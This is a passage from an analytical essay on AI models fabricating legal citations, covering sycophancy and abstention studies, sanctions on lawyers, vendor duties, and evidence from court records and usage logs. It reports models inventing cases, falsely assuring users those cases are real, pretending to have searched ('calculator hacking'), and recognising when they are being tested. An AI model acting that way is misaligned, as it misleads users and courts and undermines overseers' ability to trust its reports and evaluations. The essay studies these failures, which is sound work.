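*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to false sources, which nobody had given ChatGPT in *Mata*. The researchers wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the real texts, and then with texts altered in details such as dates, scope or the relationship between two laws. The altered texts pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

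| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with real texts | Correct with altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Most of the models scored lower than that with the altered texts, so the texts had steered them towards wrong answers. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 62.6% to 13.4%, so on at least 49% of the questions it answered correctly from memory and incorrectly with the altered text. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but there were too many for luck to explain them all. This is better evidence than the false-premise test that a model can give up an answer it would otherwise have got right.

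The models deferred to a document, though, and no user wanted the wrong answer. Trusting a supplied legal text over an unreliable memory is usually sensible, and the real texts raised scores by 21 to 36 percentage points. The models also couldn't look up the originals. The finding matters for court filings mainly because users paste material into chatbots. If a user pastes in an opponent's brief or an AI-written summary that contains an invented case, the model may well treat the case as real.

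Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false sources, but their evidence is mixed. The two GPT-OSS models differ sixfold in size but scored almost the same with altered texts, and Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than the smaller Qwen-3 4B. Much of the apparent trend comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which did best with altered texts but also gained least from real ones. The order was reversed in a parallel test on medical questions, where GPT-OSS 120B got 54.8% right with misleading material and Llama 3.1 8B got 11.9%.

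### Arguing after an instruction to stop

Demir cites *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) on models that kept arguing. The researchers asked models to write "3-ply" arguments, in which one side argues from a precedent, the other side responds, and the first side replies. In the hardest test, the precedents had no relevant facts in common with the current case, and the models had instructions to stop in that case. Most produced an argument anyway. The same models rarely invented facts when a real argument was available, so they could generally read the material. The researchers single out "the ability to abstain appropriately" as something models must improve before lawyers can rely on them for substantive argument.

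Models do better when the task is to answer a question. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) tested models on legal facts, with and without an instruction that allowed them to abstain. Most models abstained more often with the instruction, even though none of the examples they saw had "I don't know" as an answer. A larger share of their answers were correct, but they gave fewer correct answers overall.

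Models may be less likely to stop when asked for an argument than when asked for a fact, which would be a problem for lawyers because briefs are arguments. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them provides only weak evidence. A model writing a 3-ply argument has to argue both sides, so favouritism towards one client is a poor explanation for the arguments it should not have made, and a tendency to finish the task seems more likely.

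### Does "prompted" mean "sycophantic"?

Two large studies of academic references varied the request instead of the user's beliefs. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models across structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser reports that no model gave a formal reference "unprompted" in 3,030 responses, and concludes that models invent references because of the request, not because of an intrinsic tendency.

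The control condition can't support that conclusion. Naser told the models "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references" and repeated the point in the question, so the zero shows that they followed instructions. A real test would have used prompts that asked for an explanation of a topic and didn't mention references at all. Models may also add material that nobody requested, as ChatGPT may have done with the quotations in *Noland*.

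The prompts that asked for references told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that could recall only five had to break one of these instructions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave about half as many references as most of the other models, and GPT-5-mini invented them at the lowest rate. This fits the idea that a model invents less if it lists fewer references than requested. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave fewer references than most, and it had one of the highest rates of invention.

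Naser's headline rates of invented references, from 11.4% to 56.8%, are probably far too high. They include references that only roughly match a real paper, but when Naser had another model check 75 of these, it found 71 to be real. Counting rough matches as real lowers the range to between 9% and 24%. Every model invented more references when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones, presumably because recent papers appear less often in training text.

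In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) found a similar effect. They gave four models 144 questions from a range of academic fields under five sets of instructions, then used software to check the 17,443 references the models produced. The table shows the share that the software could match to a real work.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
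|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph with five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Survey of the field with eight references | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claims of access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| References only from a set range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| All three constraints together | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The software could neither confirm nor reject between 36% and 61% of the remaining references, depending on the model and instructions. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were invented and four were real. The other 15 remained uncertain.

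The date limit did more damage than any other single constraint. All the date ranges ended in 2025 and most were short, so the models had to cite papers they were unlikely to have memorized. Fewer than 3% of the references had a date outside the range, which anyone could see on the page, but most of the references couldn't be confirmed. The equivalent in a court filing would be a lawyer asking for "recent Eleventh Circuit cases" and getting a nonexistent case with the right court and year.

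Whether this counts as sycophancy depends on how broadly one defines the term. If a user asks for eight recent papers and the model invents some of them, it has met the request at the expense of the truth. Under that broad definition, almost any failure to abstain is sycophantic, including GPT-4o's handling of the "[cite]" placeholders in *Kohls*, so the term no longer helps distinguish between explanations. A more useful question is whether the user's preferred *conclusion* affects fabrication. Neither study tested this. Their prompts varied the number, age and presentation of the references, but no prompt gave the user a position to support.

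### Inventions that help nobody

Models often invent authority in response to questions that favour neither side, which suggests that trying to please the user is not the main cause. When Dahl and co-authors gave GPT-4 the name of a real Supreme Court case and asked for its citation, the answer was wrong 62% of the time. When they asked it to name any authority that a given Supreme Court opinion cites, it was wrong 92% of the time, although some of those answers may have been real cases that the opinion doesn't mention.

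In the same study, adding examples to the prompt sharply raised the error rate. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a quotation from a federal appeals court decision. GPT-3.5's recorded error rate was 0% with no examples and 100% with three examples of similar questions and answers. GPT-4's rate rose from 0.1% to 63.7%. The researchers didn't count refusals as errors, so the models probably declined when they had no examples, then followed the examples by supplying a quotation. The user wanted a quotation in both conditions, but the examples made it look as if an answer was expected.

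The baseline questions in the study by Zhao and colleagues also produced many invented references, but those questions weren't entirely neutral. The example the researchers give begins "What evidence supports", which implies that supporting evidence exists.

Court filings provide almost no evidence of whether models invent cases to suit the user, because the person filing chooses which cases to cite. The invented cases in filings nearly always help that person, but this would be true even if models had no bias. Suppose a chatbot gives a lawyer ten invented cases, five for the client and five against. The lawyer uses the helpful ones and leaves out the rest, so the brief looks the same as if the chatbot had invented only helpful cases.

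A full chat history avoids this problem because it includes what the lawyer left out. The history in *Mata* still doesn't show whether the model invented cases because the lawyer wanted them, since he asked only for cases on his own side.

### A test with three framings

An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking a model the same legal question in three ways. In the neutral version, the user asks only what courts have held on the point. In the second, the user adds that they represent the claimant, and in the third, that they represent the defendant. All three should end with the same words, such as "Give the cases I should know about, or say if there are none." The prompts should not ask for *supporting* cases, because a literal answer to that request would be one-sided anyway.

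The researchers would run each version many times in fresh conversations and look up every citation. For each invented case, someone who doesn't know which version produced it would record which side its supposed holding helps. Some questions should have real authority on both sides and others on neither, so that a model can't do well just by remembering famous cases.

One thing to measure is the *slant*, which is the share of invented cases that help the claimant when the user represents the claimant, minus the same share when the user represents the defendant. It is zero if the user's side makes no difference and one if every invented case helps the user. The other is the *excess*, which is how much more often the model invents cases for a user who represents one side than for a neutral user. The table shows three possible results, with hypothetical numbers of invented cases per 1,000 citations.

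| Possible result | Neutral user | Claimant's lawyer | Defendant's lawyer | Slant | Excess per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's side has no effect | 60, of which 30 help the claimant | 60, of which 30 help the claimant | 60, of which 30 help the claimant | 0 | 0 |
| It affects only what the model invents | 60, of which 30 help the claimant | 60, of which 50 help the claimant | 60, of which 10 help the claimant | 0.67 | 0 |
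| It also makes the model invent more | 60, of which 30 help the claimant | 120, of which 90 help the claimant | 120, of which 30 help the claimant | 0.50 | 60 |

Only the bottom row would show that the user's wishes cause fabrication. A large slant in the middle row could be mistaken for the same evidence, but with no excess, a model that stopped favouring its users would invent just as many cases. I expect most models to fall somewhere between these rows, but no published result settles this.

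In a fourth version of the prompt, the claimant's lawyer could ask which cases the defendant is likely to cite. This would help to distinguish pleasing the user from following the request. A model that takes requests literally should invent cases for the defendant, while one that tells users what they hope to hear should invent fewer or say that the defendant has little to cite.

None of this would establish sycophancy in the strict sense, which also requires that the model could identify the case as false. To test that, the researchers could put each invented case in a fresh conversation, mixed with real ones, and have a user with no stake in the answer ask whether each case exists. If the model reliably flags as doubtful the invented cases it had presented to the claimant's lawyer as real, it had some means of recognising that they were false. If it presents them as real again, a capability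 limit is the better explanation.

The experiment could be fairly small. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the invention rate from 6% to 9%, it would need about 1,200 citations for each framing if errors are independent. That is about 110 documents per framing at the 11 citations per document that Liu and colleagues observed. Inventions probably cluster within documents, so a careful study would need several times as many. Liu and colleagues' 92 prompts would be a good starting point because they come from real disputes, but each would need a neutral version and a matching version written for the opposing side.

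## How much of the failure lies with the people who filed?

A case invented by a model reaches a judge only because somebody files it unchecked, and most courts consider only that failure to check, not why the model invented the case. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will called the duty to check "nondelegable" and wrote that lawyers can't meet it "by relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program". The English judges in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* took a similar view, comparing a lawyer who uses AI research to one who relies on a trainee's work.

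Some courts think the existing duty is enough. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, once considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text. It received 13 comments, many from people who thought this unnecessary because lawyers already had to give courts accurate information, and the court dropped the idea.

This approach suits judges because they can apply it without knowing how a language model works. It is also fair, since the signer could have prevented the harm by looking up the cited case. But it doesn't explain why lawyers who could lose their licences skip such a simple check, or why there was a false citation at all.

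### The reasons lawyers give

In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* reviewed dozens of cases from Charlotin's database, using court records in which lawyers explained themselves. Some blamed a lack of time. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief had a paralegal draft it and said he was too busy to review the draft carefully.

More often, lawyers blamed the people who worked for them. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free, in an area of law he didn't know, hired a freelance paralegal and filed her draft without looking up the authorities it cited. He said he hadn't realised it contained AI-generated text. A Hawaii lawyer had hired another lawyer by the day and trusted him because of his earlier work. In cases like these, the signer trusted the text because a human assistant had earned their trust, and didn't know that a chatbot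 might have written it.

Others misunderstood the tool. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted product, when she should have used Westlaw's ordinary database. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes a 2026 New York case, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, in which a supervising lawyer said he believed his firm had recently bought an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw and that he did not know how to use AI. Like Schwartz in *Mata*, these lawyers seem to have thought the answers came from a database.

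Excuses made to a judge who is deciding a punishment deserve some suspicion. In another New York case, *Idehen v. Stoute-Phillip*, a lawyer admitted using Microsoft Copilot without reading the cases, then blamed malware and hackers, then returned to his first account. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a Justice Department lawyer told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but the department's ethics office later found that he had knowingly breached his duty of candour. Admissions that hurt the speaker are easier to believe. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case that NYSBA also describes, a junior lawyer told the court, "I made a big mistake. I was lazy." She and her two supervisors had already taken a course on the ethics of AI.

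### Output that is usually right

Charlotin told OPB that AI is "just too good" but "not perfect." A lawyer in Washington, D.C., for example, told the court that he had "never had a problem or issue" with the AI tool in Lexis before it failed.

A better model can lead its users to stop checking citations, because their early checks are less likely to turn up a fabrication. Suppose a new user looks up the first 20 citations a chatbot provides. At the 25% fabrication rate that Liu and colleagues measured for early GPT-3.5 models, the chance that all 20 are real is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. At GPT-5.1's 6.57% it is about 26%, and at the best GPT-4o model's 1.23% it is about 78%. These figures treat errors as independent. If errors cluster, 20 real citations in a row are even more likely.

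Most users of the best model would therefore finish their trial without seeing a fabricated citation, and might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time. If they then stopped checking, about one in nine of their ten-citation briefs would contain a fabrication.

Experiments suggest that people also trust machines more than they should. In the Scientific American article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, Melendez (2026) describes a study in which people sorted images using advice that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the advice came from AI, people with a favourable view of AI did worse than sceptics. Attitudes to AI made no such difference when people thought the advice came from humans.

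In a second experiment, participants decided whether images showed civilians or enemy fighters and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each decision at random. Participants were mostly right at first, but they reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with.

Neither experiment reproduced a lawyer's situation, in which the advice is nearly always right and anyone with database access can look up the answer. The participants gave in to bad advice they had no way to check. A long run of good results, together with time pressure, probably better explains why the lawyers didn't check when they could have.

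### Firms with policies

Most of the lawyers on Charlotin's list work alone or in small firms, but two cases from 2026 make it hard to blame the problem on careless amateurs.

In April, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in New York for errors in an emergency motion and several related papers. Its letter, quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), lists roughly 40 corrections. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that some of them concerned passages that don't seem to appear in real cases. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the mistakes (Carrier Management, 2026).

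Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and told them in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm admitted that they had not followed its AI policy. Its separate citation review missed the AI's errors as well as others that the firm attributed at least partly to manual mistakes, which suggests the review was weak for reasons that had little to do with AI.

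The lawyer in *Leiske* was his firm's expert on AI. Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger, a large Delaware firm, chaired its AI subcommittee and was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. According to Brinsa, he used the tool to help draft and condense a brief in a dispute over legal fees. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the citations himself.

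The other side pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions on January 27, 2026. Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day without the quotation marks around the false statements of law, but with the statements still in it. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who run companies almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. Vice Chancellor Will noted that *Perconti* is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such idea.

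The edit turned misquotations into misdescribed holdings, which a text search won't expose. Rollo also complained that his opponents had not spoken to him before telling the court. Will replied that there was "nothing to negotiate" about false citations.

Rollo later accepted full responsibility, and in November Will ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. The firm would normally share responsibility under Delaware's version of Rule 11, but she spared it because it had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. She did not order Rollo to take a course because he had already taken several and led the firm's internal training.

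Ignorance of AI can't explain this case. The lack of a database is a poor explanation too, because Perplexity Enterprise is built around search, although Rollo may have asked it only to shorten text already in the brief. The failure was in not opening the cited decisions, either before filing or after the opponents had said exactly where to look.

### From $5,000 to $109,700

Penalties have grown since Judge Castel imposed $5,000 in *Mata*. The legal news service Bloomberg Law reports that in April 2025, a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Within a year, the largest penalties were more than 20 times the top of that range.

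| Case | When | Amount | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York | June 2023 | $5,000 | Joint penalty on two lawyers and their firm |
| K&L Gates and a second firm, California | May 2025 | $31,100 | Joint penalty on the firms |
| A firm and one of its partners, Illinois | 2025 | $59,500 | Payment to the opposing firm |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 to March 2026 | $109,700 | A $15,500 fine and the other side's fees |
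| Three appeals, Sixth Circuit | March 2026 | Up to $116,315 | Fines on two lawyers and the other side's fees |
| *Leiske*, Delaware | November 2026 | $2,500 | Personal payment by one lawyer |

In *Couvrette*, a family's fight over a winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months containing 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The judge struck the briefs, dismissed the claims for good and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. He used a formula from the Oregon Court of Appeals, which charges $500 to $1,000 for each hallucinated citation, as ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors* explains. The total fits $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation.

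The rest of the $109,700 was the opponents' legal fees. NYSBA reports that the lead lawyer had to pay 85% of those fees and a local colleague 15%, which would bring the lead lawyer's total to about $96,000. The plaintiffs have appealed, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software company.

Whether the Oregon order was a record, as press reports called it, depends on how one adds up the Sixth Circuit's sanctions. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total at $116,315, counting a $45,000 fine for each lawyer. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* gives $30,000 for what appears to be the same fine.

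These amounts are a poor measure of how badly the AI performed. Fees depend on how long the other side had to litigate, and judges punish evasion much more heavily than the original mistake. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers offered no explanation when their opponents exposed the fake cases, and the judge found a "total lack of remorse". In another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had cited two fake cases admitted it promptly, took its own remedial steps and was not sanctioned.

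### Do penalties deter?

The evidence that penalties work is thin. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 cases in federal courts in the first quarter of 2026. In May, Charlotin told Melendez that growth in his worldwide list had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Since AI use was still growing, penalties may have deterred some filers. But tools may also have improved, or judges may have stopped writing about each fake case.

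Repeat offenders are stronger evidence that penalties often fail. An Alabama lawyer promised the state's Supreme Court that he would not cite another invented case, then cited more "at the end of the very next sentence", as one justice put it. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York appeal, a lawyer cited six fake cases in the first brief and had cited 23 by the end, many after the opponent had complained. The firm in *Billups* restricted its lawyers to one approved AI product, but later learned that the junior lawyer had broken the policy and drafted at least ten filings containing hallucinations.

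The usual penalty may be too small. ComplexDiscovery's article puts American sanctions for the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more, and the Oregon order accounts for about three-quarters of that. Spread over the 220 federal cases, $145,000 comes to about $660 each.

Checking a brief with 30 citations, at ten minutes per citation and $300 an hour, costs $1,500. At the best GPT-4o model's error rate, the brief has about a 31% chance of containing a fabrication. If a quarter of briefs with fabrications led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $1,500 ÷ (0.31 × 0.25), or about $19,000, for the risk of a fine alone to justify the expense of checking. Discipline, a lost case and public embarrassment make being caught much worse, so the true threshold is lower.

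But this reasoning works only for a lawyer who knows the risk. Someone who believes that the tool searches a reliable database, or that an assistant has already checked the citations, will put the risk near zero, so even a large fine won't deter them. Pfefferkorn suggested to Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. A notorious case could correct people's estimate of the risk, though *Mata* was already notorious with a penalty of only $5,000. Fines on lawyers also don't deter people who represent themselves.

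Sparing firms that have policies creates another problem. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) recounts that a bankruptcy judge in Alabama declined to sanction the large firm Gordon Rees after it paid more than $55,000 in opponents' fees and adopted a cite-checking policy. The decision rewards a useful response, but combined with *Leiske*, it gives firms reason to think that a policy and a record of training will protect them even when nobody reads the cases.

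A better test of deterrence would compare states. Oregon's appeals court published a dollar penalty for each fabricated citation when most states had none, so researchers could check whether fabrications fell faster there than in neighbouring states. They would have to sample filings at random, because a court with set penalties may also look harder for fabrications. Oregon has not solved the problem. In June 2026 its Supreme Court dismissed a petition over false AI-generated citations, the first time it had addressed the issue, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

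### Rules that name the problem

Several states are making the duty more explicit. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Including holdings matters because a rule that covered only citations and quotations would have allowed Rollo's corrected brief.

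Since June 2026, New York's court rules have allowed lawyers to use AI without disclosing it. The rules also offer judges a model rule requiring lawyers to "independently ensure" that a filing contains no fictitious material. Some other courts require lawyers to label AI-assisted work. Joe Patrice, an editor at Above the Law, expects such labels to become useless once nearly all legal software includes AI, since every document would carry one.

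*Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026) proposes changing the federal rule to clarify what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. It would also remove the "safe harbor" for hallucinations, a 21-day period in which a party can withdraw a challenged paper and avoid a sanctions motion. Removing it would discourage lawyers from filing first and checking only if someone complains. But it would also weaken the incentive to withdraw false citations quickly, something courts have so far tried to encourage.

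All of these proposals concern the person who signs the filing. They might lead more people to check their citations, but they would not make a model less likely to invent a case.

### What the vendors promise

Companies that sell legal AI encourage lawyers to trust it in ways that courts punish. In *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers*, Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, offers small firms "professional-grade AI" that can save a lawyer up to 240 hours a year. It also acknowledges that courts expect lawyers to verify AI-generated citations. Reading every cited case will take up some of the hours saved.

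Researchers found substantial error rates in the early products of this kind, some of which vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. Lawyers who use the expensive tools still get caught. Law360's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia sanctioned a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations that came from one of the "most premier" research tools. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, apparently in the same case, instead describes the eight as authorities that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. Those are the errors one would expect from a tool that can find real cases but misreports them.

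Vendors can fairly point out that they tell users to check, and the Washington lawyer admitted ignoring a warning from Lexis. But a warning that appears with every answer doesn't show which citation is doubtful, and users soon learn to skip it. If a tool can detect that it found no matching opinion, it should attach the warning to that citation or leave the citation out.

A common legal principle places responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most easily. For a single brief, that is the lawyer, who only needs to open the cases. Across millions of briefs, it is probably the vendor, since one change to the product reaches every user, including people who have no access to a legal database. Both can be responsible, so making vendors pay would not require courts to excuse the people who sign the filings.

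So far the signers have paid nearly all the penalties, partly because AI vendors aren't parties to the lawsuits in which their products' errors appear. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that bad legal advice from ChatGPT had led a woman to bring frivolous actions against the insurer. Its claims include that OpenAI practised law without a licence. OpenAI told OPB that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever".

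### Filing a false citation and writing one

Fabricated citations end up in court largely because people fail to check them. In almost every case here, somebody could have looked up the authority and didn't. That failure explains less about why the model wrote the citation, although users influence that through what they ask for.

In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a federal patent case in Kansas, a lawyer told ChatGPT to play a judge and "write an order that denies the motion to strike with caselaw support". According to NYSBA, ChatGPT cited a real case for helpful statements that the case doesn't contain. The lawyer admitted to the court that he had not confirmed the authorities. That failure explains how the false statements came to be filed, and his prompt probably explains which side they favoured. But ChatGPT could have written the order with a note that it had no case to support it, and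 nothing the lawyer did or failed to do explains why it didn't.

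## What can court records prove about how AI behaves in real use?

Court records prove that models in ordinary use invent legal authorities for people who have a lot to lose. The records rarely prove what caused a model to do this, because a judge can punish a lawyer for a false citation without knowing what the lawyer typed or how the model replied.

### Real users and opponents who check

Cases that reach court come from real use, and the people involved have strong reasons to establish whether a citation is false. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a prisoner accused lawyers for the former head of the state's prison system of fabricating citations in two motions. Three of the lawyers confirmed, in writing and at a hearing, that ChatGPT had made up the citations. Few researchers studying real use get such clear evidence that a citation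 was false and where it came from. This evidence allowed Stanford researchers to build PhantomDocket from filings in which fabricated citations had been caught.

The model used for a court filing also had no reason to treat the task as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from ordinary use by having it classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The model's reasoning also touched on how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from tests of misbehaviour such as scheming, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

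A model that recognises a citation test may take more care than it would with a lawyer's hurried request, so experiments could understate how often models invent case law. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

### What the record leaves out

Court records usually don't include the user's conversation with the AI, and the user may have good reason to keep it out. In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), from the same Alabama court, the judge found four invented quotations attributed to real cases in a brief by lawyer Gregory Harp. Harp denied that AI had written any of the brief, but he admitted using ChatGPT for "a general search" and offered to retrieve the history. On April 20, 2026, the judge ordered him to hand over every ChatGPT conversation related to the case. Three days later, Harp deleted his account and collected a refund of $5.27, which ended his access before the deadline.

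The judge inferred that the history would have shown ChatGPT writing the quotations. That was a fair response to destroyed evidence, but it doesn't establish what Harp asked or whether ChatGPT warned him. As in *Prososki*, the judge noted that the outcome would be the same whether or not the lawyer had used AI.

Many records don't identify the AI tool. Pfefferkorn found that the tool was identified in only 34 of 114 cases involving US lawyers, and the version appears even less often. Harp's emails show he bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription four days before filing. That narrows down the version but doesn't identify it, since subscribers could choose between several models.

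Court records also lag behind the technology. Harp filed his brief in November 2025, and the judge sanctioned him nearly six months later, in May 2026. OpenAI released the four models that Williams and colleagues studied at a rate of about one every two months. At that pace, the model used for a brief like Harp's would be about three releases old by the time of the sanctions order.

The most serious gap in court records is that they leave out fabrications that were avoided or caught before filing. If a model says it knows of no case like the one a lawyer asked for, or the lawyer looks up an invented case and deletes it, no judge hears about it.

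### How far one case moves the odds

A rough calculation shows how little we can learn about the cause from a single case. Suppose that a capability limit, dishonest confidence and sycophancy are equally likely at the start and that only one is at work, though in practice they can combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A lawyer asks a model for a case supporting an argument that no court has accepted, and the model generates a fake one. When the lawyer asks whether the case is real, the model answers yes. The table gives the assumed probability of each response under each explanation.

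| Response | Capability limit | Dishonest confidence | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a supporting case | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Says it is real, to a user who hopes so | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Says it is real, to a user who doubts it | 70% | 50% | 30% |

When a user asks a model whether a citation is real, only sycophancy makes the answer depend on the user's tone. A model that is dishonestly confident has doubts it may admit when asked, so it is less likely to wrongly say yes than a model that lacks the capability to tell.

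Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the response if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. After the invented case, the explanations have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. If the model then assures a hopeful user, the products are 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21, 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.72, gives the second row below.

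| Evidence | Capability limit | Dishonest confidence | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case only | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Plus a false assurance to a hopeful user | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| Plus a false assurance to a doubtful user | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Plus a false assurance, tone unknown | 35% | 25% | 40% |

An invented case on its own barely changes the odds between the explanations, and even that small change assumes we picked the conversation at random. Courts receive so many filings that some would contain invented cases whichever explanation was true, so finding one in a court record should change the odds even less.

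The fact that an invented case supports the user's side is little evidence of why the model invented it. The New York State Bar Association observes that AI's inventions often favour the person who asked, and suggests that this may be because models tend to give a wrong answer rather than admit ignorance. Someone else could cite the same pattern as evidence of sycophancy.

The false assurance is more informative, but only if we know how the user asked. It raises the probability of sycophancy to 50% if the user was hopeful and lowers it to 25% if the user was doubtful. The lawyer's conflicting accounts in *Mata* leave his tone unclear. If both tones are equally likely, the probability stays at 40%.

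Lawyers can choose which conversations to disclose, which weakens the evidence further. The lawyer in *Mata* submitted screenshots that helped to excuse him. A lawyer whose chatbot had admitted that a case was fake would have a reason to withhold that conversation, so the conversations lawyers volunteer probably make the models look worse than the ones they withhold.

### Incident databases

Incident databases cover harms that never reach a judge, but most of their information comes from the press. The AI Incident Database groups 58 reports on *Mata*, including CBS News' *A lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing* (2023), into a single incident, so the case is counted only once. A fake case cited by an unknown litigant may attract no reports, and news stories seldom include more of the conversation with the AI than the court file does.

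### Developers' usage logs

Developers can see much more than court records show. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5 then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting predictions with the model's behaviour after release.

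One kind is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it has searched for something. This closely resembles ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese*. It is probably what the calculator test in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 measures. In real use, GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations. Court records can't provide such a rate for any behaviour.

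The method is better at measuring than at predicting. Most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate, but its forecast for calculator hacking, 1.7 cases per 100,000, was about 21 times too low. Across all 20 categories, its forecasts were no better on the researchers' main measure than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model.

Logs can also contain evidence of dishonest confidence that court records lack. For categories such as deception, the grader read the model's full reasoning. It would be able to see if a model wrote in its reasoning that it could not confirm a case, then cited the case without a warning. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to users, so even a complete chat history filed in court would leave it out.

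But these logs exclude much of the professional use that matters here. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI learn from their conversations, and traffic from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. The logs would therefore exclude a law firm with a business account and any conversation in which a lawyer uploaded the other side's brief, but they might include someone who used a free account while suing without a lawyer. OpenAI also published only aggregate rates, so outsiders can't pick out the legal questions.

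Outsiders have access to WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations to predict the behaviour of newer models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. Anyone could search WildChat for requests for case law and look up every case cited in the replies. That would give a fabrication rate from real use that also counts the times the models declined, but only for very old models.

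### Audits of academic references

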